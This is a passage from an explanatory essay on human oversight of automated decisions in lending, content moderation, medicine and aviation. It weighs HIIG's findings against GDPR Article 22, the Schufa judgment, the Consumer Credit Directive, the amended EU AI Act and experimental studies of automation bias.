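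The crash of Air France flight 447, which is not part of HIIG's study, shows why the question is difficult. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had full power over the controls but did not understand what the aircraft was doing. A bank adviser facing a red light may instead understand the situation but lack the power to change the outcome.

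Aviation could also provide better evidence than the credit study. Flight recorders store what the crew and the automation did, and researchers can watch pilots take over in a simulator. HIIG has not said whether its fieldwork uses either source. If the fieldwork relied only on interviews, it would have the same weakness as the credit study.

### What might carry over to medicine

The subtitle of Stenzel's article in *Recht der Medizin*, an Austrian journal of medical law, refers to transferable findings on the responsible governance of partly or fully automated decisions. That wording and the lack of a medical case study suggest that the article applies lessons from other fields rather than reporting new fieldwork. It should not count as evidence about how doctors work with AI.

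The project took a similar approach at the Vienna conference. The programme, Sigmund Freud PrivatUniversität's *3. Österreichischer Digitalrechtstag* (2026), lists a talk by Kettemann on findings from case studies. Most of the other talks were about liability, including that of doctors and makers of AI-based medical products.

Some of the project's findings could plausibly apply in a hospital. If software passes a radiologist only the X-rays it classifies with low confidence, the radiologist will not see a tumour that the software missed with high confidence. A radiologist with seconds per image would also have some of the same problems as a content moderator. These are reasons to check how a hospital selects cases for review and how much time it allows for each one.

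Other findings may not transfer to medicine. A missed tumour often shows up later, so a hospital that follows its patients can learn about mistakes that a bank would never discover. Doctors also owe their patients professional duties that bank advisers do not owe applicants. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers would have to compare diagnoses made with and without the software and track the patients' outcomes.

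## What the findings mean for the EU AI Act's oversight rules

European law restricted automated decisions years before the EU adopted the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

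The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which tempts organisations to add a reviewer who rubber-stamps the output. In a case about the credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed off one way of avoiding the rule.

### The Schufa judgment

A lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency Schufa supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held. Schufa told her her score and outlined its methods, but it called the weighting of her data a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

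The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

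Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly: a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. This reading is plausible, but the Court ruled on a score that one company passes to another. It did not say how carefully a bank employee must examine a recommendation from the bank's own software. In HIIG's traffic-light system, the Schufa score is only one input, so a court would first have to establish how far the score determines the colour.

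### A right to human review of loan decisions

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, largely avoids the dispute about "solely" because Article 18(8) gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant about this right and how to contest the decision.

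Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's summary of the Austrian bill. Germany's law took effect that day, so it is too early for figures on how many refused applicants ask for a review.

The right to a review could help correct some of the errors that escalation misses, such as the 10 wrong refusals in the invented example of 1,000 loan applications. Each of those applicants could now ask for a review and may know something that the form left out. But the right helps only people who use it, and Article 18(8) doesn't specify who must carry out the review or what powers that person needs. If a bank gave the task to an adviser who cannot change a red light, the applicant could discuss the refusal but not get it reversed.

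### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop AI systems and market them or put them into service under their own name, and deployers, who use them. Its current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

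- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

A provider can meet the duty on automation bias with just a warning, but a person who has read the warning may still trust the machine too much.

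Article 26 requires deployers to give the oversight task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is more specific only about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act has no similar staffing rule for decisions on loan applications.

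None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. A listed system already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore buy scoring software in 2027 that does not meet Article 14 and use it for years.

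The amendments also weakened a more general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) they need only take measures to support that understanding. This removes some pressure to fix a problem found in HIIG's credit study, where some bank staff did not know whether their software was AI. The training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

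### Which of HIIG's factors the Act covers

The table compares the factors from the credit study, and the time pressure found in content moderation, with the wording of the Act. This comparison is not a HIIG finding. Züger and colleagues write that their influencing factors can help to judge legal requirements for human intervention, but that their paper only refers to the regulatory debate.

| Factor | What the Act requires | What it leaves to the organisation |
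|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the software | Instructions that cover accuracy, limits and known risks; trained overseers | How much training is enough |
| Transparency and interface | A design that lets people interpret and oversee the system | Whether staff use the information they have |
| Decision latitude | The ability and authority to override the output | How managers react when someone does |
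| Escalation | The ability to step in | Which cases reach a person |
| Incentives | No specific rule | Bonuses and targets |
| Error culture | No specific rule | Whether staff fear the consequences of a mistake |
| Time per case | No minimum, only "necessary support" | Staffing and workload |

The Act covers what a provider can build or document far better than it covers the conditions of daily work. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out oversight measures. For example, a bank could give an adviser an excellent interface and full authority to override the system, but structure his bonus so that he loses money by doing so.

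Regulators could still argue that someone with 30 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support". Providers must also describe the oversight measures in their instructions, which deployers must follow, so a provider could require at least ten minutes of human review for a refusal. But a product that takes up so much staff time is harder to sell, which gives providers a reason to keep their instructions vague.

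Lenders must also assess how high-risk credit scoring affects fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, and they must send the results to the supervisory authority. The European Commission's AI Office must write a template for the assessment. If the template included questions about caseloads, bonuses and the number of overrides, supervisors would learn about these factors, which the Act does not specify.

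### Which systems Article 14 reaches

Another law firm's summary, Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), notes that Annex III includes credit scoring. But software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires that it "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Software that only follows rules written by people does not infer in this sense. If HIIG's interviewees described their banks' software correctly, Article 14 may not cover it, even though the adviser using it faces most of the problems the Article is meant to address.

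A rating learned from past loans is more likely to count as AI. But logistic regression, the method BaFin found to be typical, may not qualify, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some established uses of it. If a bank feeds the learned score into fixed rules, the classification will also depend on whether a supervisor treats the score and the rules as one system or two. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive avoid this problem because both cover automated processing of personal data whether or not it counts as AI.

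Content moderation is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems integrated into very large platforms, according to Orrick, but that does not make them high-risk. Moderators therefore depend mainly on the Digital Services Act and on voluntary codes such as HIIG's. Annex III does list software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a tool that measures how fast moderators work could be high-risk even though the tool that deletes posts is not.

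Medical software is high-risk if EU law on medical devices requires an independent body to assess it, as it normally does for software that helps with diagnosis. Article 14 should apply to this software from August 2028. But according to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission may limit Article 14 for products whose own safety law gives at least equal protection. That power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to put competent people in charge of oversight.

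Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI in aircraft that falls under EU aviation safety law. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain aviation rules. Aviation law still determines how much training and authority pilots get, and it regulates both in far more detail than the AI Act does.

### What outside studies found

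Even where Article 14 applies, it only helps if people can carry out the oversight it calls for. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents concerning two disputed US risk assessment tools. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed software look safe and let agencies blame junior staff when it fails.

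An online experiment in Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) illustrates the first of these harms. When participants had to hand over a decision completely, 66 percent preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser. The share rose by 7 percentage points if they could adjust the recommendation. Yet they were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations, and their changes made the final decisions worse overall. The participants were not trained overseers, however, and a bank analyst might do better.

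Evidence on professionals is not much more encouraging. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment with radiologists in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

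Explanations may not solve this. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. Their choices were significantly worse when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. This complicates both Article 14, which relies on people interpreting the output correctly, and HIIG's call for more understandable systems. Overseers need to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

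The study closest to HIIG's work comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others received none. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

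These results support HIIG's view that incentives matter and point to a serious gap in the Act. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says effective oversight requires that overseers have the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override and intentions that fit the role. The Act at least partly covers the first three, but it can't make an employee want to protect an applicant against the bank. If reviewers follow unfair software as readily as fair software, a bank may get fairer decisions by improving the software than by adding another reviewer.

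### Would better conditions help?

A defender of human oversight can reply that many of its failures happened under poor conditions. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff worked under targets that rewarded a high number of notices. Neither case shows how a trained reviewer with enough time and a supportive employer would have performed.

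The reply is fair, and HIIG's approach depends on it. It works less well for the radiologists, who were qualified for the task and still followed wrong suggestions. Defenders of oversight also risk explaining every failure by another missing condition. To avoid this, they would have to name the conditions in advance and test them.

Such a test would use cases with known correct answers, including some that the software gets wrong with high confidence. Researchers would randomly assign the cases to the software alone, to people alone, to reviewers working under ordinary conditions and to reviewers with the promised time, training and incentives. They would have to count both the errors that reviewers correct and those they introduce. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Ordinary reviewers correct 20 of these errors but introduce 30 new ones, which leaves 60. The well-supported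 reviewers correct 30 and introduce five, which leaves 25. This result would support the reply, especially if it lasted for months, since vigilance and skills fade with time.

Researchers could then change one condition at a time to test, for example, whether extra minutes help more than a different bonus. In lending, they would also need to get around the missing data on refused applicants, either by using constructed loan files or by persuading a bank to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Constructed files are cheaper, but people may review them differently when no real customer is waiting.

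The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics set in advance, but it does not expressly require them to include the future overseers in those tests. Green proposes that a government agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then win public approval, before it can use an algorithm. A supervisor could ask a bank for similar evidence under Article 14, starting with how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how many correct results they changed.
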